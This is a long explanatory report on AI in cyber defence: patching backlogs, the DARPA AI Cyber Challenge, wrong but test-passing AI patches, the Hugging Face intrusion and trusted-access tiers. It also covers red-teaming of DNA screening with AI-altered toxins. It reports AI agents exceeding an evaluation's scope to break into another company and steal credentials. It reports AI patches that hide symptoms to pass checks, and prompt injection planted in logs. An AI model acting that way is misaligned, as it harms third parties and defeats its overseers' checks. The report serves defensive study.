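If repair takes a year and attackers are fast, the chance that the fix comes first is 0.8 × *e*⁻² = 11%. Finding the flaw earlier hardly helps. Even if defenders have already found it, as with the thousands of flaws in Anthropic's queue, the chance is only *e*⁻² = 14%. In the left-hand column, the same delay lowers the chance much less because few attackers are looking.

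A year is a plausible assumption for open-source code. Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,596 reports by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those early reports, 61% of them would still have been open in November, more than five months later. Excluding the duplicates that Anthropic has since removed would lower that figure, as would counting any repairs it has missed, but users still have to install the patches. If other companies' models catch up in the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected in June, many of these flaws will still be open when the odds shift to those in the right-hand column.

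Anthropic responded partly by setting up a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for open-source security in August. TNW (2026) reports that the grants will pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating that work, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack. According to SecurityWeek, the grants come as Claude credits. These pay for more scanning and draft patches, but the shortage is of people with the time and knowledge to approve them. AI-written patches could shorten the wait for fixes if maintainers come to trust them.

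Another approach is to make unknown flaws harder to reach without finding them first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used Claude to search 25 open-source projects for code that was needlessly exposed to strangers. They reported 493 issues, including 94 combinations of settings that silently turned off a security control. One pair of options, in the software for 21 years, let a server that was supposed to require a certificate accept connections from anyone.

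In OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, about 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature processed data from strangers even when the administrator had turned the feature off. The maintainers needed two releases to fix this because their first fix left two gaps. Their changes cut the code that an outsider can reach before logging in by about a fifth, and made any unknown flaws in the part they closed off much harder to exploit. In the model's terms, this lowers *a* for many flaws at once.

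### Firms outside the programme

Anthropic's terms exclude companies from China and Russia, or under their control, and the programme's early members were overwhelmingly American. Mosk compares the effect to an export control set by a private company. If his estimates are right, firms with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed from their products, relative to firms without it. The excluded firms have AI of their own, and the UK's AI Security Institute judged the best Chinese models about as good at cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier, so the disadvantage may last only months. But Glasswing was meant to give its chosen defenders a head start of roughly that length.

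The exclusion also harms people outside China. People all over the world use Chinese routers and cameras, and criminals combine infected devices into networks to attack others. In Mosk's data, most of the exploited flaws in Chinese products are in such devices. The first evidence of an attack on a published flaw in these products comes a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the same day for Glasswing firms' products, so there is often time to release a fix. The owner then has to install it, on a router that may not have been touched for years.

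## The AI Cyber Challenge: fixing flaws automatically

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, ran it with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. DARPA announced the winners in August 2025. Project Glasswing later ran short of people to do the work that the contest had tried to automate.

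About 40 teams entered. In August 2024 a semifinal cut them to seven, which received $2 million each on condition that they publish their systems after the final. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won the final and received another $4 million. The New York security firm Trail of Bits came second.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the final, and its authors include members of three competing teams and of the company that organised the contest. The organisers planted 63 flaws across 24 open-source projects, such as the network analyser Wireshark, so that they could use real software and still know the right answers. Most were new variations on old flaws, so that a language model could not recall the fix from its training data. The systems worked alone for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on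 computing and $50,000 on language models. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, the systems could use the internet only to reach approved models and to get what was needed to build the systems.

### How one system repairs a flaw

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, first tries to make a program crash. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a file name and never checks the name's length. A longer name overwrites whatever lies next to it in memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Atlantis uses fuzzing, which means running the program repeatedly with slightly altered inputs and keeping those that reach new parts of the code. Random changes may never produce a file that the program accepts, so language models also read the code and write short scripts that generate valid files. One AI agent looks for an input that reaches the suspicious line, and another alters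 that input until the program crashes. The input that causes the crash is called a proof of vulnerability.

A language model then reads the crash report and the surrounding code to find the cause, which in the example is the missing length check. Atlantis has eight patching agents of different designs, some of them ordinary coding tools, and stops as soon as one produces a patch that passes its checks. The patch might reject names longer than 64 bytes.

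To test the patch, Atlantis applies it and rebuilds the program. Compiling Wireshark can take eight minutes, so the system reuses earlier builds and recompiles only what has changed. It runs the new version on the input that caused the crash, and then runs the project's own tests. If the program doesn't compile, still crashes or fails a test, Atlantis sends the error back to the agent, which tries again. A language model also checks whether the patch fixes the cause of the crash. Before submitting the patch, Atlantis tries it on other crashing inputs, since several crashes can come from one flaw.

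Atlantis allowed a total of 30 minutes per flaw. In one Wireshark task, compiling took most of that time, and the system failed to repair a flaw that one of its agents could fix under laboratory conditions.

### What the teams found and fixed

In the semifinal, the systems together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them, according to DARPA (2024). They also found one real flaw, in the database program SQLite3. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of the final.

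| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Real flaws patched | not reported | 11 |

Teams patched 43 flaws, which is 80% of the 54 they found and 68% of all the planted flaws. DARPA's text wrongly says they patched 68% of the flaws they found. Part of the rise in patching since the semifinal may come from a rule change. In the 2024 semifinal, a team had to prove a flaw itself before it could score for the patch, but in the final it didn't.

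The totals combine the results of seven systems, and even the best of them had large gaps. Atlantis silently failed on every task from Apache POI, a library for reading Office files. The second- and third-placed systems stopped scoring partway through, probably because Wireshark filled their disks. Many of the planted flaws were fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer without AI on all 63, and it found 34, including 30 of the 40 in C. It found only 4 of the 23 in Java, where an input often must follow a complicated format to reach the flaw. Language models helped most with problems of this kind.

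The real flaws are a better test than the planted ones because nobody designed them for a contest. DARPA counted 11 patches for 18 real flaws, or 61%. Zhang and colleagues later counted 12 patches for 25 real flaws, or 48%. Both rates are well below the 80% for planted flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists all 11 patches under Java and none under C.

DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task and the average time to patch at 45 minutes. It compared the cost with bug bounties, which run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But according to its slides, a "task" could be any successful submission, including a proof without a patch or a correct verdict on an alert from a code scanner. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 per task implies about 2,360 successes. With seven teams and 63 planted flaws, some of these must have been repeats, and one broken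 system submitted over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. The total comes to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched. This overstates what one system would cost, since it includes the duplicated work of all seven, but it's a fairer comparison with a bounty than $152.

### Passing the tests with a wrong patch

A correct patch had to remove the flaw without changing the program's normal behaviour. The organisers tested each patch against every team's crashing inputs, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail. They also checked submissions by hand after the contest, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the patching part of Atlantis.

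The manual check was necessary because automatic tests cover only part of what can go wrong. A crashing input takes one route to the flaw, and an attacker may find another. The project's own tests cover only behaviour someone thought to test. In an image library, one AI-written patch stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures. In a library for compressed files, another patch rewrote links inside the archive when it should only have checked that they were safe. When a program went into an endless loop, agents often capped the number of repetitions without fixing the cause.

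Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave the 63 planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on a model from early 2025. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but experts who read them judged 20 (38%) to be wrong. A simple patching agent from Atlantis produced 57 passing patches, of which 26 (46%) were wrong. The better contest systems made fewer errors, with 16% of Atlantis's submitted patches wrong and 21% of those from Buttercup, built by Trail of Bits. The more accurate systems tested patches against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the program again after patching it, or had a language model review the patch.

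An error rate of 20% barely reduced a team's score in the contest. The penalties that Zhang and colleagues list fit a score multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of a team's submissions on a task that were correct. A team lost 6% of its points at *r* = 0.5 and 0.2% at *r* = 0.8. A wrong patch could lose the team more points if it was bundled with other evidence. Errors matter more to a maintainer who merges patches without reading them. If each patch has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that ten patches are all right is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%.

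Newer models make fewer such mistakes. In February 2026 the winning team, Team Atlanta, gave the same 63 flaws to ten combinations of coding tool and model and checked all 630 resulting patches by hand. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best combination correctly fixed about 45 flaws, compared with 33 for the 2025 version of Claude Code. About 20% of the best combination's patches that passed the automatic checks were still wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest combination. The team sells none of the models it tested, but it ran each combination only once, so small differences between them mean little. It found 145 wrong patches in all and sorted them by type, with some counted under more than one.

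| What was wrong | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed normal behaviour | 55 | A correct check for missing data, followed by an early exit that skipped later steps |
| Hid the symptom | 38 | Enlarging a buffer without correcting the miscalculation that overran it |
| Too weak a check | 28 | A size limit that still let through huge memory requests |
| Wrong function or data type | 15 | Relying on a packet length that the attacker controls |
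| Wrong strategy | 15 | Restricting a dangerous lookup feature that should have been turned off |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | |

Team Atlanta also had several agents patch the same flaw and asked a model to choose among the results. This did at least as well as the best single agent, and three candidates were enough. Seeing the patches side by side apparently makes a superficial one easier to spot, though the method fails when all the candidates are wrong.

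A larger study had much worse results. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) covers 6,080 patches that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six recent flaws in software such as Linux and Chrome. Only 26% fixed the flaw cleanly. Another 20% fixed it but changed something else, and 54% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. Of the patches that closed the flaw, more than a third only blocked the known route to it. 1Password is a password-manager vendor, and it has published its patches and tools so that others can check them.

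These models were newer than the ones Team Atlanta tested, so the gap comes from the task. 1Password picked flaws whose repair required changes in several places, and it deliberately included mistakes about the cause in some prompts. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% with correct guidance and fell to 15% with wrong guidance. Critics told the company that its settings, such as cost limits, may have held the agents back, and in October it acknowledged this. The 26% is therefore a poor estimate for an average flaw but a reasonable warning about difficult ones. A patch attempt cost under $3, so at a 26% success rate a clean fix costs roughly $8 to $11, and an expert still has to pick it out from the others.

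Tim Jarret of the security vendor Veracode also distinguishes between easy and hard cases. He told CyberScoop that automation can easily patch SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands through a form. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, can often be exploited in several ways and may need a person to close them all. The Hacker News cites Veracode's finding that about 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a security risk, but that figure covers writing code in general, not patches.

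### From the contest to everyday use

All seven finalists published their systems, but hardly anyone else could run them. More than half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems depended on the contest's cloud environment, which had since closed. Atlantis needed over 20 rented servers. The researchers, several of them from Team Atlanta, built a framework that lets such systems run locally. They moved Atlantis to it and found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them high-severity, in eight open-source projects.

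DARPA and ARPA-H had set aside $1.4 million to help the teams fit their technology into software that critical infrastructure relies on. It is unclear how much of it hospitals or utilities now use. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described adoption as future work. They noted that the contest's budgets ran to hundreds of dollars per task, whereas a volunteer maintainer needs something cheap that runs on one computer.

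AI companies have meanwhile built tools of their own. Google DeepMind announced CodeMender in October 2025 and said it had already contributed 72 human-reviewed fixes to open-source projects. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes a similar agent, which the company renamed Codex Security in March 2026. OpenAI reported 10,561 high-severity findings when it launched the agent under the new name, according to The Hacker News (2026). Much less is public about how many of the proposed fixes were correct.

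Claude Security, the tool behind Anthropic's figure of 2,100 flaws patched in three weeks, scans code and proposes fixes for people to review, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026). Nobody outside the company has checked those patches the way Team Atlanta checked its 630. Help Net Security's *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (2026) reports that since October the tool has also rescanned code as it changes, marked a flaw as fixed when a patch arrives, and reopened it if the flaw returns. Rescanning should catch some incomplete fixes, but not a patch that breaks something unrelated to security.

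Trail of Bits, the contest's runner-up, now has engineers working full-time with OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects. OpenAI reports hundreds of security issues found and dozens of patches merged. The engineers do the checking that the contest rules had left to machines.

### What still takes time

Cheap patches can add to the work of the people who must approve them. According to Chin and colleagues, the curl project closed its bug bounty programme after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, complained that Google sent them valid reports without patches, which they called "CVE slop". Reports with tested patches would have helped them more, but somebody who knows the code still has to read each patch carefully, because one in five is wrong.

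In the race between attackers and defenders, the whole time it takes to repair a flaw matters, and finding and patching it are only part of that time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fix takes a week to write, two weeks for maintainers to review and 60 days for users to install, or 81 days in all. If AI cuts the writing to 45 minutes, the total falls to about 74 days, which is 9% less.

Users will also get less time to install patches. Anthropic's new deadlines for 2027 cut the wait between releasing a patch and publishing the flaw's full details to 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company argues that other people's models will increasingly find the same flaws, so secrecy is less useful than it was. For critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, it will instead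 agree on a schedule with the vendor. Changes to internet protocols also get more time, because many independent products have to change together.

Hospitals and power plants have good reasons to install security updates slowly. A faulty update can stop a scanner or a control system, so staff test updates on a spare machine first and install them when they can safely shut the equipment down. Security rules for the North American power grid give operators 35 days to assess a new patch, and 35 more to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk. But delay also leaves systems open to attack. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through Windows computers whose owners had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier, and hospitals across England had to cancel appointments.

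The one-in-five error rate could slow installation even if patches arrive faster. A hospital that expects some AI-written patches to change how a program behaves has more reason to test each one.

Even installing patches immediately would not stop every attack. According to Google Cloud, Google's security firm Mandiant estimates that attackers exploit flaws on average seven days before a patch exists. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few used long before their discovery could skew it heavily. When attackers exploit a flaw before a patch exists, defenders gain more from finding the flaw earlier than from installing the patch faster.

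Some equipment never gets a patch. The maker of an old medical device or industrial controller may have gone out of business or stopped issuing updates, and an AI system can't easily repair a program whose source code only the maker has. Even if a working patch exists, the owner may not be allowed to alter a certified device. The remaining options are to replace the machine or keep it off any network that an attacker can reach.

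## Hugging Face, July 2026: detecting an attack run by AI

When a patch comes too late or not at all, defenders have to find the intruder and remove it. Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets, had to do this in July 2026. Over a weekend, a system of AI agents broke into part of the company's internal infrastructure, collected credentials such as access keys for its cloud services, and moved through several clusters of servers. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that it had detected and analysed the attack largely with AI of its own. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its policy blueprint of October 2026, that the intruders were its own models, which were running with reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity evaluation and had not been instructed to attack Hugging Face.

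The agents accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models and datasets it publishes or the software it distributes. A tampered model or package would have reached everyone who downloaded it, so this finding mattered to far more people than the theft did. When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it was still checking whether partners' or customers' data had been accessed.

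### From alerts to a timeline

Every login, program start and network connection on a large system leaves a record, and monitoring software raises an alert when a record looks unusual. Most alerts have harmless causes, such as an engineer logging in from a hotel. Deciding which alerts deserve attention is called triage. In an AI-assisted system, software groups alerts that involve the same machine, account or period, and a language model assesses whether each group looks like an attack. Hugging Face has described its system only in outline. A language model sorts the alerts, and the company spotted the break-in by connecting several suspicious signals.

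Grouping warning signals by machine can eliminate many false alarms. Suppose that on any day, each of a hypothetical company's 1,000 machines has a 1% chance of running an unfamiliar program and a 1% chance of using a password in an unfamiliar place, both for harmless reasons. Either signal alone produces about ten false alarms a day. If the two are independent, they coincide on one machine only about once in ten days, while an intruder will often set off both. But a software update can also trigger both signals on hundreds of machines at once. A language model can help identify these false alarms if it is also given the note announcing the update.

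*BlueSTAR* (2026), a research design for automated defence, responds to some events with fixed rules before the language model is involved. If an ordinary program reads the memory where Windows keeps login secrets, a rule ends the session. If a machine's traffic resembles that of remote-control malware, another rule disconnects the machine from the network. The language model then gets a list of the actions taken and looks for what the rules missed. Fixed rules react faster than any person, but a rule triggered by mistake can shut down a machine that customers depend on. They therefore suit only events that almost never have an innocent explanation.

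An alert also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Hugging Face does not say how long after the intruder's first action the first alert came, or how long after the alert it responded. It later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this one took longer. The log of the attack holds more than 17,000 events, or about six a minute if they were spread evenly over two days. At that rate, the intruder could take roughly 90 more actions during a 15-minute delay and more than 4,000 during a 12-hour delay.

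After discovering the break-in, Hugging Face ran AI agents over the log to find out what the intruder had done. The agents put the events in order, extracted traces that could reveal the same intruder elsewhere, listed the credentials it had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Nobody timed a human team on the same log, but the claim is plausible. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 17,000 entries would need 47 hours, or about six working days. Experienced investigators would use scripts to skip much of that reading, so the time saved over a good team may have been smaller.

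The list of credentials is urgent because an intruder with a working key can return after the company has closed the original hole. Overlooking a key is therefore worse than listing one by mistake, which only leads the company to change it unnecessarily. As well as revoking the credentials it knew about, Hugging Face began replacing others as a precaution. It also rebuilt the affected machines and brought in outside forensic specialists. Outside checks are also sensible because an attack log contains text that the attacker wrote, and an attacker who expects AI analysts could plant instructions in it to mislead them.

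### Safeguards that blocked the investigators

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, which run on their developers' servers. The requests had to include real attack commands, attack code and traces of the software that had controlled the intrusion, and the developers' safeguards blocked them. The safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, since both would send much the same text.

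The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face does not regard the episode as an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it shared its experience with their developers. It advises others to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need one.

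OpenCode, which makes a popular coding tool, had a similar experience in October. Attackers stole some customers' keys for AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and continued the attack for 48 hours. OpenCode's co-creator Dax Raad wrote that the leading models helped at first and then began to refuse, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, which relays a report by Axios. The refusals apparently began when the investigation turned to code that might be malicious. A refusal at that stage is worse than one at the start, because the team already depends on the tool.

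### Vetting the defenders

Trusted access addresses this problem by checking the person as well as the request. OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, and let individuals prove their identity through an automated check (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses less security work, to vetted researchers. This version could also examine compiled programs without their source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Incident responders need this ability because malware rarely comes with its source code.

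OpenAI admits so many people because it doesn't expect a few American labs to keep advanced hacking ability to themselves for long, as it wrote in an action plan that April. The plan proposed tiers of vetted users instead of a small approved group, according to TechInformed, and extended access to local governments and smaller operators of critical infrastructure.

Since August the programme, now called Daybreak, has had a Blue tier for general defence and a Red tier for authorised security research with more advanced models (Exame, *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa*, 2026). In November OpenAI offered its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Red customers first. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed (The Vanguard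 USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, 2026).

In the October blueprint, OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. It wants governments to require AI developers, the services that host models, and their users to secure the systems they control. It also wants governments to help modernise cyber defences, and the whole effort to address older problems such as weak access controls and underpaid maintenance. OpenAI sells the tools it wants defenders to have. The July incident is a poor example of such a window, because Hugging Face was subject to the full safeguards of commercial models while its attacker ran with reduced ones.

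Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers in October. The Hacker News reports how the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 performed on 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench test.

| Access | Meant for | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | General use | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | Incident response, taking malware apart, checking flaws | 46 | Not reported |
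| Red Team Access | The same, plus authorised penetration testing | 0 | 34 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of safety systems, by a few organisations | Not reported | Not reported |

The model completed 34 tasks both with Red Team Access and with no safeguards, so Red Team Access did not reduce what legitimate testers could do on this test. The equal scores also mean that an impostor who passed the vetting would get the model's full ability. The tasks are evidently offensive, since Defense Access blocked almost all of them and Red Team Access allowed every one. The result therefore measures how well Defense Access blocks attack work, but not how often it would refuse a genuine investigator, which was Hugging Face's problem. Anthropic could measure that refusal rate by giving the model logs from real break-ins and counting the refusals.

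Organisations that buy Claude through Anthropic's developer platform or its enterprise plan can apply for any tier. Anthropic says individuals, including open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, can apply for Defense Access. In July the programme was free but required users to let the company retain their data, according to Anthropic's support pages. A customer that normally allows no retention could set up a separate workspace for the programme. Retained records make misuse easier to trace, but a company investigating a break-in would leave a copy of its attack log, possibly including stolen passwords, with an outside firm.

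### Reaching smaller defenders

A closed coalition such as Project Glasswing is the easiest arrangement to supervise, because the developer knows every member. It suits makers of widely used software, but it does little for a town hall or a firm like OpenCode during an attack, since neither is likely to be a member.

Checking applicants' identities lets access programmes admit many more people, but the checks take time. *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, an article in Mint by two Yale law students, reports that OpenCode had applied to OpenAI's programme before the attack and happened to be accepted during it. An organisation that first learns of such programmes when its systems fail may have to wait for days. The article therefore proposes an emergency line that would give verified victims about 72 hours of monitored access to models without safeguards. The US government's cyber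 security agency could help to confirm who is calling, because nearly 7,800 operators of critical infrastructure already use its free scanning service and it has warned organisations of attacks more than 4,300 times since late 2022.

The proposal fixes the delay only for organisations the agency already knows. A small company unknown to the agency would still have to prove itself during the emergency, and victims outside the United States would need their own line. Three days without safeguards would also be useful to a criminal, who could break into an obscure firm and then call for help in its name. The proposal relies on the law against lying to a federal agency to prevent this, but that law would do little to deter a gang abroad.

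Attackers also steal accounts. Google's investigators found underground shops that resell stolen access to AI models for 10 cents to $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Some victims' bills rose by more than $100,000 in a day. A verified account is a more attractive target than an ordinary account because its model refuses fewer requests. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI has added stricter account security for GPT-6 Cyber and makes the model check in more often during high-risk work.

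Defenders don't have to apply for access to open-weight models, and using one gives attackers nothing they couldn't already download. But someone has to provide the hardware and know how to set the model up. One commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a much smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, would be good enough for a company without many servers. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four Sparks, small AI computers made by Nvidia. Neither gave test results. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by some months, though Hugging Face evidently didn't need the best one to read its log.

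Many small organisations have nobody who could run either kind of model during an attack, so they would probably gain more from AI built into a service they already pay for. In August, OpenAI announced in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that it was expanding a scheme that puts its security models into security companies' products. Eleven days later, Anthropic promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) to make its strong Mythos 5 model available in partners' tools. This moves the vetting to the security company, which knows its customers and has staff on call at weekends. The price remains a problem for a rural hospital.

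In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help for such essential services through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The sum is not a cash grant, and the subsidised access lasts six months, according to Exame. That may help an organisation repair existing flaws, but the organisation will need monitoring for as long as it has computers.

Government agencies have found it easier to get access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that by November, NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency ENISA and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland had received access to the company's security models. The results it gives concern software flaws. For example, the Polish team used the models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, which MikroTik then fixed. OpenAI lists investigating suspicious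 activity among the programme's uses but gives no figures for it.

### What detection misses

General models did badly in one test of finding attacks on their own. In *Cyber defense benchmark* (2026), Ambuj Kumar and colleagues at Simbian, a company that sells AI security agents, tested several models on threat hunting, which means searching records for signs of an intruder without an alert to start from. Even the best model missed the great majority of the malicious events. Simbian has a commercial interest in showing that a general model isn't enough, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would do.

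A model that misses most malicious events can still catch most attacks, because an attack can produce many events. For illustration, suppose a model flags each malicious event with an independent probability of 5%. An intruder who produces ten events would go undetected 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), but one who produces 100 would go undetected only 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). The real odds of detection are worse, because a model that doesn't recognise a technique will tend to miss every event it produces.

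Simbian's result is also consistent with Hugging Face's, because Hugging Face's AI had easier tasks than hunting through mostly innocent records. Its language model started from alerts that other software had raised, and its agents later worked through a log of actions that the company already attributed to the attacker. Hugging Face's success is therefore stronger evidence that AI speeds up an investigation than that it can find a careful intruder.

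A fair test of an attack detector has to include harmless cases, because a detector that flagged everything would never miss an attack. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) introduces SIABENCH, a test that mixes harmless and malicious material as security staff encounter it at work. Hugging Face has not published how many false alarms its triage raises in a normal week. Without that number, another company can't tell whether the same system would help its staff or wear them out.

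Attackers' current methods make them easier to detect. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers criminals and spies who use AI agents in live intrusions. Some of them run open-source tools written for penetration testers. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using one of these tools, ARTEX, against banks, hospitals, energy companies and other organisations since at least August. According to Help Net Security, Google's analysts think such tools "trade stealth for velocity", working fast but leaving traces in network traffic and code.

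Google also described what it considers the first case of attackers automating every step from finding a flaw to exploiting it. Investigators found a system named exploit_agent on a server that its operators had left exposed. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, works out which flaw the patch repairs, then writes and launches an attack without human involvement. The server also held victims' data and scripts for guessing passwords and planting webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script removed rival attackers' webshells.

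The victims' data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, notes that the attribution rests on Russian-language comments in the code and that Google named no group or government. Comments are easy to fake, though attackers have less reason to fake them on a server they don't expect anyone to see.

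Google's evidence probably overstates how noisy AI attackers are, because investigators study only the intrusions that somebody noticed. They found exploit_agent because its operators had been careless with a server. Google expects these attacks to become stealthier as the tools improve. Noise can also help the attacker, as the decoy activity at Hugging Face did. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two serious flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online. Most were apparently written by AI and did not work, but security researchers had to check each one.

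Even so, monitoring limits what an intruder can do, because avoiding detection usually means working slowly. An agent that took one action every ten minutes would need 118 days to produce the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log. A skilled intruder would need far fewer steps, and one running many slow break-ins at once loses less by waiting. But each extra day gives the defenders another chance to notice, provided somebody is on duty to read the alerts.

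## The Paraphrase Project: screening DNA orders against AI-designed proteins

The attack on Hugging Face took place entirely on computers. Someone who wants to use a toxin or a virus as a weapon has to make it physically, which gives defenders a chance to intervene before anyone gets hurt. One place to do so is at companies that make DNA to order, such as Twist Bioscience in San Francisco.

Their customers mostly want to study proteins, which carry out nearly all the functions of living cells. A protein is a chain of building blocks called amino acids. The order of the amino acids, called the protein's sequence, largely determines the shape the protein folds into, and the shape largely determines what it does. DNA stores the sequence, so a scientist who wants to test a new protein first orders the DNA for it. Most orders are for medicine, farming or industry, but a criminal could try to order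 the gene for a toxin in the same way.

Many companies therefore screen their orders. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, software compares the ordered DNA, and the protein it encodes, with a database of known toxins and pathogens, and staff review any close match. The company also checks who the customer is and whether the order fits the research they describe. Governments regulate toxins and pathogens by name and don't supply the sequences, as Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains, so the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with more than 40 members in ten countries, has had to help compile the sequences.

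This check assumes that a dangerous protein resembles a known one. That was reasonable for a long time, because most proteins people used came from nature or were slightly changed versions of natural ones. But AI design tools can propose proteins unlike anything in nature, and no database can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. A typical protein has about 300 amino acids of 20 kinds, which allows 20³⁰⁰, or about 10³⁹⁰, sequences. James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at Twist and chairs the consortium, told a Microsoft Research podcast that AI design tools break the link between resemblance and risk.

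### Testing the screening software

In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to propose thousands of altered versions of ricin, a plant toxin. They asked two large DNA suppliers, Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies, to run the altered versions through their screening software, which missed nearly all of them. They called the work the Paraphrase Project because the altered proteins were meant to keep their function while their sequences changed, much as a paraphrase keeps the meaning of a sentence in different words.

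The makers of the screening software updated their tools to recognise the altered ricin, which took one to two weeks on the major platforms, according to Wittmann. To find out whether the fix worked for other proteins, the team and the software makers built a larger test from 62 controlled toxins and 10 viral proteins, generating about 76,000 variants. Other software predicted the shape of each variant. Those with a reliable prediction and a shape close to the original mattered most, because they were the most likely to still function.

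The existing tools recognised nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants. After most of the software makers had updated their products, the average rate was 72%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is for one weak tool and the second is an average.

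The 72% covers all the variants, including many that probably wouldn't work. The updated tools flagged about 97% of the variants most likely to work, which is the more useful figure for security. The roughly 3% they missed isn't an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker would not know which variants the software misses and would still need a protein that works.

More sensitive software can also flag more harmless orders. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, the standard program for similarity searches, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly pointed to a pathogen or toxin. Each false alarm takes staff time and delays a legitimate customer, so suppliers have a commercial reason not to set their software too strictly.

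### Whether the altered proteins would work

The team did all of this on computers and never made the proteins. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Michigan Public (*AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, 2025) that laboratory work would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might rule it out.

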